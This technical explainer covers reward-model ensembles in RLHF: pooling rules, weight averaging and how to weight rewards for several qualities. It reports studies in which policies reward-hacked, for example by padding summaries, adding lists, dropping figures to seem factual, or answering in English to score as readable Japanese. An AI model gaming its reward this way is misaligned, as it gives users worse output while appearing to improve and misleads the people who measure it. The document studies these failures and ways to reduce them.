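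The average correlation between reward models fell as training continued, and fell most when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was substantially lower between models with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the size of the fall is hard to state precisely.

This happens because training reinforces the reward model's errors as strongly as its correct judgements. If a model overrates a response by one point, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 28 at β = 0.3 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation policies at both values with PPO, which in practice only approximates the optimal policy. The policy comes to favour responses that its own reward model overrates, and a second reward model that does not share the error scores them lower.

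Some of the fall in correlation may be harmless. A heavily trained policy tends to write similar responses to the same prompt, and two reward models without serious faults can easily rank near-identical summaries differently. Falling correlation is therefore a reason to look at the responses, but does not by itself prove reward hacking.

### What averaging five models gains

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example from the helpfulness task, in which one model gave a good score to an off-topic reply and the rest of the ensemble corrected it. They compared single models with ensembles of five, whose members differed either only in fine-tuning or in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They also added a small penalty during training that kept the sum of the two scores in each preference pair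 close to zero. This fixes the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined for each prompt.

A larger T5 reward model, not used to train the policies, evaluated the summaries. The next table shows the share of Reddit posts for which this model scored the best of 64 summaries above one from the starting policy. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five models, same pretraining | Five models, different pretraining |
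|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Averaging helped at every size, and varying the pretraining made the gain about twice as large or more. On helpfulness, with 32 responses per prompt and 3-billion-parameter models, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6% in the same order. In the table, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, which have slightly more parameters in total than one 3-billion-parameter model, did about as well as that model. A developer with a fixed budget for scoring responses should therefore compare an ensemble with a single larger model before choosing the ensemble.

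The evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not seen that data, to choose between responses from the trained and starting policies. Its choices also favoured policies trained with ensembles over those trained with single reward models. On summaries, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did significantly better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but on helpfulness the difference was not significant.

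The ensembles also delayed over-optimisation during reinforcement learning without preventing it. On helpfulness, with 220-million-parameter reward models, the evaluator's score changed as follows when the researchers weakened the KL penalty:

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
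| Average of five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The policy trained with the ensemble that had different pretraining also got worse eventually, but only after much more training. With larger reward models, the evaluator measured no such decline for these ensembles. PaLM 2's judgements were less favourable than the evaluator's and showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the starting policy.

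The benefit of different pretraining also varied with model size and task. On Reddit summaries at the weakest penalty, β = 0.01, the 770-million-parameter ensembles scored 2.04 with different pretraining and 1.56 with the same pretraining. At 3 billion parameters the scores were 2.37 and 2.36, compared with 1.73 for a single model, so most of the improvement at that size came from using five models instead of one. On the factual summaries, both kinds of ensemble gained little.

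### Faults that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on each member of an ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models, and another on the ensemble's average. The members had different pretraining, which made the ensemble more diverse than one whose members share it. When they compared the policies' responses with those in the preference data, they found large changes in style that averaging had not prevented.

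In the helpfulness preference data, about 8% of responses contain lists, and the share is about the same for preferred and rejected responses. After training, the ensemble's policy and three of the five policies trained on single members of the ensemble used lists in roughly 50% of their responses.

On the Reddit task, the summaries from the ensemble's policy doubled in both length and a measure of how much they copied from the post. People had shown a slight preference for longer and more extractive summaries, and training exaggerated it far beyond anything in the data. On the news task, where the reward was factuality, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and all five ensemble members rewarded this change. A summary without figures can't contain a wrong one, so leaving them out is an easy way to raise the factuality score. Roit and colleagues' policies had also become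 more factual partly by dropping details.

These cases show why an ensemble's agreement is not evidence of safety. Suppose the preferred summaries in the training data are slightly longer, and five reward models have each learned to add between 0.02 and 0.04 points per extra word. Two summaries in that data might differ by five words, so length contributes at most 0.2 points and hardly affects the predictions. If the policy adds 50 words of padding, the bonus grows to between 1 and 2 points. The models disagree about its size, but each one predicts that people will prefer the padded summary at least 73% of the time. The policy can raise every model's score by adding words, and averaging the scores does not remove the bonus.

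Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failure in similar terms. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between the classes they learned to separate, but underestimate it far from their training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy's responses into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. It is not surprising that the models extrapolated alike, since all 25 for a task were trained on the same labels, and even those pretrained separately had the same architecture and were pretrained on samples of the same web text.

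The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The reward models may have associated lists with something else that people liked, such as apparent thoroughness, but the experiment did not test this.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement cannot reveal a shared fault. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error with two independent parts: a part $c$ that is common to all the models and a part $u_j$ that is specific to model $j$. If the specific parts are independent of one another and equally variable, then

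$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}(\text{disagreement}) = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean, after removing any constant differences between models for each prompt. The common error $c$ is missing from the second formula. With five models and purely specific errors of variance 1, the disagreement is 0.8 and the averaged score has an error variance of only 0.2. If the errors are instead entirely common, with the same variance, the disagreement is zero and the averaged score is as unreliable as any single model.

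No statistic computed from the scores alone can detect an error that every model shares. Suppose every model scores lists one point too high. The scores would be the same if lists really deserved the extra point. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as people's judgements of the responses.

Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much independent information a panel of real judges provides. Four judges reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. If all the judges were equally noisy, their errors would have an average correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The researchers note that they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole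 panel, so the true figure could be higher than 1.5. The test also used small models.

### Evidence from newer reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues' models are small and old by current standards. There is no known repeat of their experiment, with fixed preference data and several pretraining runs, on models from 2025 or 2026. Pretraining a large current model five times would be very expensive. Newer measurements each cover only part of the question.

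The nearest equivalent, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), varied only the last stage of training. It trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with its own output layer on top of one frozen language model, Gemma-2B-it. On four sets of test prompts, the ten scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a typical spread of about two points. However, some of this spread may come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt, which does not affect how the model ranks the responses.

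Rankings avoid that problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used three public reward models to rank ten responses from a Qwen3 model to each of 300 prompts. The 13-billion-parameter UltraRM and a Qwen-based Skywork model disagreed on 40.3% of pairs of responses and ranked the same response first for only 19.7% of prompts. UltraRM and a Llama-based Skywork model disagreed on 31.0% of pairs and shared a top choice for 35.7% of prompts. Two random rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs and share a top choice for 10% of prompts.

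Eisenstein and colleagues found more agreement between T5 models with different pretraining, which shared a top choice for 50% of posts when there were eight summaries to choose from and 40% when there were sixteen. But UltraRM and the Skywork models learned from different preference data, so some of their disagreement may reflect differences in what the labellers preferred. Their figures are useful to a developer combining public reward models, but they don't show how much models trained on the same preferences would disagree.

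Newer evidence suggests that the underlying language model also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Each group ranked text from its own base model, or from a close relative, slightly higher than the other groups did. The pattern remained when the researchers separated the models by preference data. A developer who trains a policy and a reward model from the same base may therefore get a reward that slightly favours the policy's existing style.

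In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabularies and the Gemma models about 256,000. The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer, but the models also shared some biases. For example, they tended to overrate frequent tokens. Single tokens are very different from ordinary responses, so the results are better evidence of how reward models behave outside their training data than of how they behave in everyday use.

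*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two reward models making the same error on a factual question. The task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are equally correct answers. A Skywork model scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, and ArmoRM scored them 0.084 and 0.032. Both models also scored Farah below Jack Sock, who did not win that year, so averaging their scores would still rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that score differences between equally good answers do more harm than random noise, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

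### Measuring disagreement before training

A developer can estimate these effects for a particular set of reward models before a full training run. The following procedure adapts the measurements above, and its first three steps need no new labels.

1. **Score the same responses with every model.** Take a few hundred prompts from the intended use and sample 16 responses to each from the starting policy. Include reward models with different pretraining if possible, since models that share a pretrained copy will make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

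2. **Compare the rankings within each prompt.** Calculate Spearman's correlation between two models' scores for the 16 responses, and average it over the prompts. Do not pool all the responses into one correlation. Some prompts get higher scores than others from every model, and this can make two models look consistent even if they rank the responses to each prompt differently. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit in which an overall correlation badly overstated a judge's ability to pick the best of four responses to a prompt.

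3. **Compare the top picks.** Record the share of prompts for which two models choose different responses. With 16 responses, random choices would differ 94% of the time. Then check how much each model values the other's choice compared with a random response. If it values the choice nearly as highly as its own, the responses were probably close in quality and the disagreement matters little.

4. **Repeat the comparison on a trained policy's responses.** Train a trial policy against one reward model with a weak KL penalty, or use responses from an earlier policy. If the correlation drops sharply, the reward models' agreement on the starting policy's responses says little about how they will behave during training. Read a sample of the responses to rule out the possibility that they have simply become too similar to rank.

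5. **Have people judge the most disputed pairs.** Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, provide a way to find them. They put each model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate how strongly it favours one response in a pair over the other. They then select the pairs for which two models differ most in this respect. From 1,000 prompts they selected ten pairs for each combination of ten reward models, 450 in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better response. The reward models matched its choices between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time. These percentages describe the hardest cases and depend on one language model's judgement, so they are not estimates of ordinary accuracy. But a model that loses most of its disputes is a poor candidate for an ensemble.

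6. **Have people judge responses that every model likes.** Take these from the trial policy, and compare their length, format and amount of copying with the preferred responses in the training data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, a count of lists would have revealed a fault on which most of the reward models agreed.

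## Pooling several reward models of the same quality

Training needs one reward for each response, so a developer with five reward models for the same quality must combine their scores into one. The method of combining them makes little difference when the models agree, but it matters when one model scores a response far below the others, because that model may have detected a fault that the others didn't, or it may be wrong.

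### Five rules and a disputed summary

Suppose five factuality models score two summaries of the same post. Summary P receives 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and −2.0. Summary Q receives 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Write $\bar r$ for the mean of a summary's scores and $s^2$ for their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Five common rules then give these results:

| Rule | P | Q | Higher score |
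|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, $\bar r$ | 0.44 | 0.50 | Q |
| Median (the middle score) | 1.00 | 0.50 | P |
| Minimum | −2.00 | 0.40 | Q |
| Mean minus standard deviation, $\bar r - s$ | −0.78 | 0.44 | Q |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance, here $\bar r - 0.5\,s^2$ | −0.31 | 0.50 | Q |

The size of the gap between the two summaries' pooled rewards affects training, as does which summary scores higher. If the starting policy produced the two summaries equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 would produce P 1.6 times as often as Q under the median. It would produce Q 1.06 times as often as P under the mean, and 11 times as often under the minimum.

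The choice of rule depends on how reliable one believes the fifth model to be. The mean makes sense if all five models are about equally reliable and their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the mean offers no special protection against one faulty model. If a single model overrates a response by 5 points, the mean still rises by 1, and the policy can learn to exploit that error.

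The median suits a developer who thinks an outlying score usually comes from a broken model. Two of the five models can be wrong by any amount, and the median will still lie within the range of the other three. But if only the fifth model penalises P for an invented fact, the median discards that penalty.

The minimum is the right choice if the lowest score is usually closest to the truth. The pooled score overrates a response only if every model does. However, if one model scores a style unreasonably low, every response in that style can get a low pooled score.

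The last two rules penalise disagreement whichever side the outlier is on. A response that the five models scored −0.32, −0.12, −0.22, −0.02 and 2.88 would have the same mean and variance as P, and therefore the same penalty. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a multiple of the variance that works for one set of reward models may be far too large for another.

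Every rule except the mean is also sensitive to the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves in each model's scores for a prompt. If the fifth model had scored every summary of this post 3 points higher, giving P 1.0 and Q 3.5, its predicted preferences would be the same, and Q's mean would still be 0.06 higher than P's. But P would now have the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.4, and would also rank higher under both penalties.

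A developer can remove these constants by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting each model's average for that prompt from its scores. A training penalty like that of Eisenstein and colleagues also limits their size.

### One formula for several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single principle. Imagine an opponent who wants the pooled score to be as low as possible and may choose the weight $w_i$ on each of the $k$ models. The weights must add up to one, and the opponent pays a charge for moving away from equal weights. The charge is β times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones, so the pooled score is

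$$\tilde r = \min_{w} \Big( \sum_i w_i r_i + \beta \sum_i w_i \log (k\,w_i) \Big)$$

At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one model to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires $r_i + \beta \log w_i$ to be the same for every model, which makes $w_i$ proportional to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$. Low scores therefore get more weight. Substituting these weights into the first expression gives

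$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \Big( \frac{1}{k} \sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta} \Big)$$

At β = 1, the opponent puts 84% of the weight on the model that gives P a low score, instead of 20%. P's effective reward is −0.57 and Q's is 0.50.

When β is large, moving away from equal weights is expensive, and the formula tends to the mean. When β is small, the opponent can put nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula tends to the minimum. Between these limits, expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

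$$\tilde r = \bar r - \frac{s^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed distance from the mean. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty, with a multiple of $1/(2\beta)$. This is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, but P's scores don't look like one. With four scores close together and one far below, its $\kappa_3$ is −2.7, and the variance penalty ignores it.

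| β | P, full formula | P, variance penalty | Q, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.57 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −7.05 | 0.48 |

At β = 0.1 the variance penalty puts P far below its lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in an example with ten models, eight of which score a response highly. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give poor estimates of $\kappa_3$ and the later terms. But five models also give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%, and the full formula has the advantage of never falling below the lowest score.

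Uncertainty alone doesn't require a pessimistic rule. Hahami and colleagues also work through a Bayesian version, which averages over the possible rewards and has no opponent. It gives the same formula with both signs reversed, $\beta \log$ of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which raises the score of a disputed response. At β = 1, P would score 0.84 and Q 0.50. The pessimistic rule lowers P's score instead because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward models overrate.

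For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues give the opponent's penalty the same β as the KL penalty on the policy, though they say the two need not be equal. Their paper is purely theoretical, and earlier experiments give this default little support. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues got their best results from the variance penalty with a KL penalty of 0.01. The default would then multiply the variance by 50, whereas they used multiples such as 0.1 and 0.5.

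### Testing the rules against a gold model

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using a large gold reward model as the ground truth. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 general instructions. They made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate how often human labellers disagree, and ran the main comparisons on both versions. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The five members of each ensemble were fine-tuned from the same network on the same data, and differed only in the starting values of their output layers and the order of the examples.

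For best-of-*n*, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Choosing by a pooled score from 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean did with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward and penalising variance each reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Combining either of these pessimistic rules with a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

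The variance among the five models' scores suggests why. When the researchers trained on the mean with noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5 times during training, as the policy moved towards responses that some of the models overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by about 20%. A small increase is unsurprising because the penalty directly discourages variance, but the gold score was also higher.

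Four or five members worked better than three, with little difference between four and five, and most reasonable multiples of the variance worked well. Ensembling added to the gains from larger reward models and more preference data. But the setting probably favoured ensembles, because different training runs can fit randomly flipped labels in different ways. Human errors often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues found faults of that kind that every member of an ensemble shared.

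### Averaging the models instead of their scores

An ensemble of five reward models requires keeping five networks in memory and running all of them on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the networks' parameters, or weights, into a single reward model. The method still requires several fine-tuning runs, but scoring a response takes no more memory or computation than with one model. Developers can average the weights of trained policies in a similar way.

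Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so the same position in each may do a different job. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network avoid this problem because they start with the same arrangement and usually stay close to it. If $\phi_0$ is the shared starting point and run $i$ changes the weights by a small amount $\delta_i$, the score is approximately

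$$r_{\phi_0 + \delta_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\phi_0}(x,y) + \nabla r_{\phi_0}(x,y) \cdot \delta_i$$

This approximation is linear in $\delta_i$, so averaging the changes gives nearly the same score as averaging the models' scores. The approximation could fail for larger changes, so Ramé and colleagues tested it by mixing the weights of two reward models in varying proportions. Each mixture's accuracy was at least the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. Earlier research had found that this property, called linear mode connectivity, does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

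The models must also differ enough for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of internal units that training switches off at random). They also started some models from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. Before training each model, they trained its new output layer alone, which kept the layer's random initial values from disturbing the shared features.

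When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a share $p$ of the training runs learn some feature, averaging scores makes the feature's influence proportional to $p$, and averaging weights makes it proportional to $p^2$. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps a fifth of its influence under score averaging and a twenty-fifth under weight averaging. This may also help explain why optimising against the mean score led to over-optimisation in Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels.

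A feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full influence either way. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the reward models rely on summary length, their average will too.

The main test used the Reddit summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues. A policy trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of six others won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. PaLM-L, a large language model, judged the comparisons and had also labelled the reward models' training data. The result therefore shows that the first policy matched PaLM-L's preferences better, and the test would not penalise it for learning any bias in them. A larger, separately pretrained reward model also gave higher scores to policies trained against weight-averaged reward models.

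The researchers had the resources to run ordinary ensembles of only two models, so the six-model result does not compare the two methods fairly. With two models each, averaging weights still did better. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

Averaging the models' weights produces one model with one score, so the developer can no longer see when the original models disagree, take the minimum of their scores or penalise the variance between them. The models must also share their pretraining, which is a drawback because Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained models usually make better ensembles.

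Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, obtain several scores using little more computing resources than one model. They train one shared network with three output layers that each return a score, and use the lowest. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, their policy reached about the same gold score as one trained on the minimum of three separate models. They trained the shared network for only one pass through the preference data, and the separate models for three. The test covered one dataset, and the three scores come from the same internal features, so a fault in those features can affect them all.

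According to Hahami and colleagues, later work has increasingly estimated uncertainty from a single model. Some researchers fit a normal distribution to the output layer's possible scores, which takes one pass through the network. Others train a model to predict the whole range of plausible rewards. A 2026 method sends the responses with the most uncertain reward scores to a stronger language model to judge.

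### Whether disagreement predicts error

A variance penalty helps only if the reward models disagree more about the responses they misjudge. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) gives reason to doubt that they do, because it found that an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly correlated with its errors. Each model in the ensemble started with different values in its final layer and learned from a different random resample of the preference data. The ensemble's averaged predictions were still well calibrated, so when it gave a 70% chance that people would prefer a response, they did so about 70% of the time.

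Gleave and Irving also used the disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label next. Labelling the disputed pairs did not improve the reward models faster than labelling random ones, as it should have if the disagreement had identified gaps in what the models had learned. They suspected that fine-tuning all the members from one language model had made them too similar, and suggested pretraining several.

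Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their shared network did well because they used varied instructions, whereas Gleave and Irving worked on summarisation. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and the two sets of results are compatible without it. Taking the minimum across output layers can help by stopping the policy from exploiting any one layer, even if the amount of disagreement between layers is a poor guide to the size of the error.

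In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab added a limit on what pooling can achieve when the developer selects the best of many responses. They assume that the pooled score is right on average and that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. If the pooled error has variance $v$, the winner among $K$ responses is then overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v \log K}$$

With 32 responses and a single model whose error variance is 1, the limit is 2.6 points. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces it to 1.2. The measurements of real judges imply an average correlation of about 0.56, which gives five models a pooled error variance of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.56 = 0.65$ and a limit of 2.1. Correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging, and sampling more responses gradually offsets the rest.

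They also compared pooling rules on school-level maths problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and each rule used five judges' scores to choose one answer per problem. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems, and the mean did so for 12. The minimum and a penalty for disagreement each got 13, but a difference of one problem could easily be due to chance. Using five judges instead of one improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average.

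These numbers are low because the small model rarely solved a problem, and only about 40% of the problems had any correct answer to find. The test used best-of-*n* on one task, so it does not contradict Coste and colleagues, who saw the largest differences between rules under much heavier optimisation. It suggests that at modest values of *n*, having several judges matters more than the choice of rule.

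### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more cautious initial training can lead to more reward hacking later. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of β, where a larger β should keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning on maths problems and compared the rise in its reward with the rise in its accuracy. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up the periods when the reward had risen faster than accuracy, was 31 for β = 0.31, 43 for β = 1.0 and 146 for β = 2.38.

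The experiment did not test pessimistic pooling, because the reward in all three cases was the plain mean of three small reward models. Only the DPO stage was designed to vary in how conservative it was. But the KL penalty in the second stage also rose with β, so it is unclear which stage caused the difference. Three results would also come out in increasing order by chance one time in six.

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is also weak. They argue that a large β makes the policy's responses less varied, which makes hacking easier. But the measured variety was almost the same for all three policies, and the proof in their appendix implies that a larger β makes responses more varied. By their own definition, the reward had risen less than accuracy for most of the training. The paper gives a reason to test a conservative starting policy before relying on it, but no reason to avoid the minimum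 or a variance penalty.

### When pooling is worth its cost

Training and running five separate reward models takes about five times as much compute as one of the same size. The extra compute is easiest to justify when the reward models are small compared with the policy, since generating the responses then uses most of the compute. Pooling is also more worthwhile when the labels are noisy or the developer plans to train far from the starting policy. If training will be light, a single reward model with an ordinary KL penalty may do almost as well.

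If the reward models all come from one pretrained network, averaging their weights or training several output layers is likely to give much of the benefit of pooling, with little more compute than running a single model. Models with different pretraining have to score each response separately. Pooling doesn't correct faults that all the models share, so money for a sixth similar model would usually be better spent on having people check the policy's responses.

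For separate scores, the mean is a sensible starting point because it needs no tuning and the arbitrary constants don't affect how it ranks responses to a prompt. To test whether a pessimistic rule would do better, a developer can remove those constants, collect pairs like P and Q in which one model gives a low score to the response the others prefer, and ask people which response is better. If people usually agree with the one model, taking the minimum or penalising disagreement should help. If they usually agree with the majority, those rules would mostly penalise good responses.

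## Adding up reward models for different qualities

A completeness model and a factuality model can disagree about two summaries and both be right, since a thorough summary may contain an invented detail. The developer then has to decide how much factuality to give up for a more complete summary. The usual method is a weighted sum, which *GDPO* (2026) describes as common practice. With reward models $r_1$ to $r_K$ and weights $w_1$ to $w_K$, the reward is

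$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y)$$

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one quality can be traded for the other. If completeness has a weight of 0.6 and factuality 0.3, a summary that gains one point of completeness can lose two points of factuality and keep the same reward. The overall size of the weights matters too, because doubling every weight has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

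As with the mean of an ensemble, the arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt does not affect what the policy learns.

### Scale as a hidden weight

Weights reflect a developer's priorities only if the scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose that, among summaries of the same post, completeness scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and factuality scores 0.5. If both have a weight of 1, an improvement of one standard deviation adds 2 points of reward for completeness but only 0.5 for factuality, so completeness has four times the influence. A summary one standard deviation above average in completeness and three below in factuality would still receive half a point more reward than an average summary.

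Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this. For an unweighted sum, the correlation between one reward and the total is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, R) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i \, \sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma_R$ is that of the total, and Cov is the covariance. If completeness and factuality are uncorrelated in the example, their correlations with the total are 0.97 and 0.24.

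The problem is worse when the qualities conflict. If completeness and factuality have a correlation of −0.5, factuality's correlation with the total falls to −0.28. Training on the sum would then initially make summaries less factual, even though factuality has a positive weight. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation between the two qualities is below −0.25.

Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added a score for accuracy to a score for readability, which varied more. One policy, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. In one example it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini chose this policy's translations over the starting model's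 only 35.6% of the time. When they put the two rewards on the same scale before adding them, the figure rose to 68.8%. The plain sum did improve on two other starting models, but by less than the rescaled sum.

*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in training a text-to-speech model. Without rescaling, the reward with the higher variance improved faster and the other more slowly.

The standard remedy is to standardise each model's scores, by subtracting their mean $\mu_k$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

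$$z_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Every set of scores then has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the hidden weight, while subtracting the mean has no effect on the policy. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) estimates the standard deviations from about 5% of the training data and sets each weight to $1/\sigma_k$. It then doubles the weight on the reward for covering the right topics, a factor chosen by testing on development data.

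The developer should divide each model's scores by their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, because the policy chooses among those responses. Suppose a completeness model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 within each prompt, and its average score per prompt has a standard deviation of 3.0. Over all responses, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{4 + 9} = 3.6$. Dividing by 3.6 leaves a standard deviation of only 0.55 within each prompt. A factuality model whose average is the same for every prompt would have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt after division by its own overall standard deviation, giving it almost twice the influence.

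Some developers instead rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) used statistics from the training data to do this for three reward models that score Reddit summaries. Rescaling can leave much of the problem unsolved, because two sets of scores can cover the same range but vary by very different amounts within it. A few extreme scores can also squeeze the rest into a narrow band.

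However, a developer does not always want each quality to have equal influence. If nearly every summary is accurate, factuality scores may have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it would magnify trivial differences and noise in the reward model. Before relying on standardised scores, a developer should read some pairs of summaries whose scores differ by one standard deviation and check that the difference is visible.

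### Three summaries and the limit of weights

Suppose a developer has standardised the scores, and then subtracts the scores of a good reference summary of the same post. A score of 0 now means "as good as the reference" on that quality. The policy can write three summaries:

| Summary | Completeness | Factuality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, with an invented detail | 3 | −1 | 2.0 |
| B: accurate, but omits a main point | −1 | 3 | 2.0 |
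| C: decent on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Many readers would choose C, the only summary without a serious fault, but the sum ranks it last. Changing the weights does not help. Let $w$ be the weight on completeness and $1-w$ the weight on factuality. The rewards are then

$$R_A = 3w - (1-w) = 4w - 1 \qquad R_B = -w + 3(1-w) = 3 - 4w \qquad R_C = 0.9$$

C beats A only if $4w - 1 < 0.9$, which requires $w < 0.475$. It beats B only if $3 - 4w < 0.9$, which requires $w > 0.525$. No weight satisfies both conditions.

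A graph of completeness against factuality shows why. All three summaries lie on the Pareto front, since no available summary is at least as good as any of them on both qualities and better on one. But C lies in a dent in the front, because the straight line from A to B passes through the point (1, 1), which is better than C on both qualities. A weighted sum gives that point the average of A's and B's rewards, so for any $w$, at least one of A and B scores higher than C. If C had scored 1.1 on both qualities, it would have been beyond the line and had the highest reward for any $w$ between 0.475 and 0.525.

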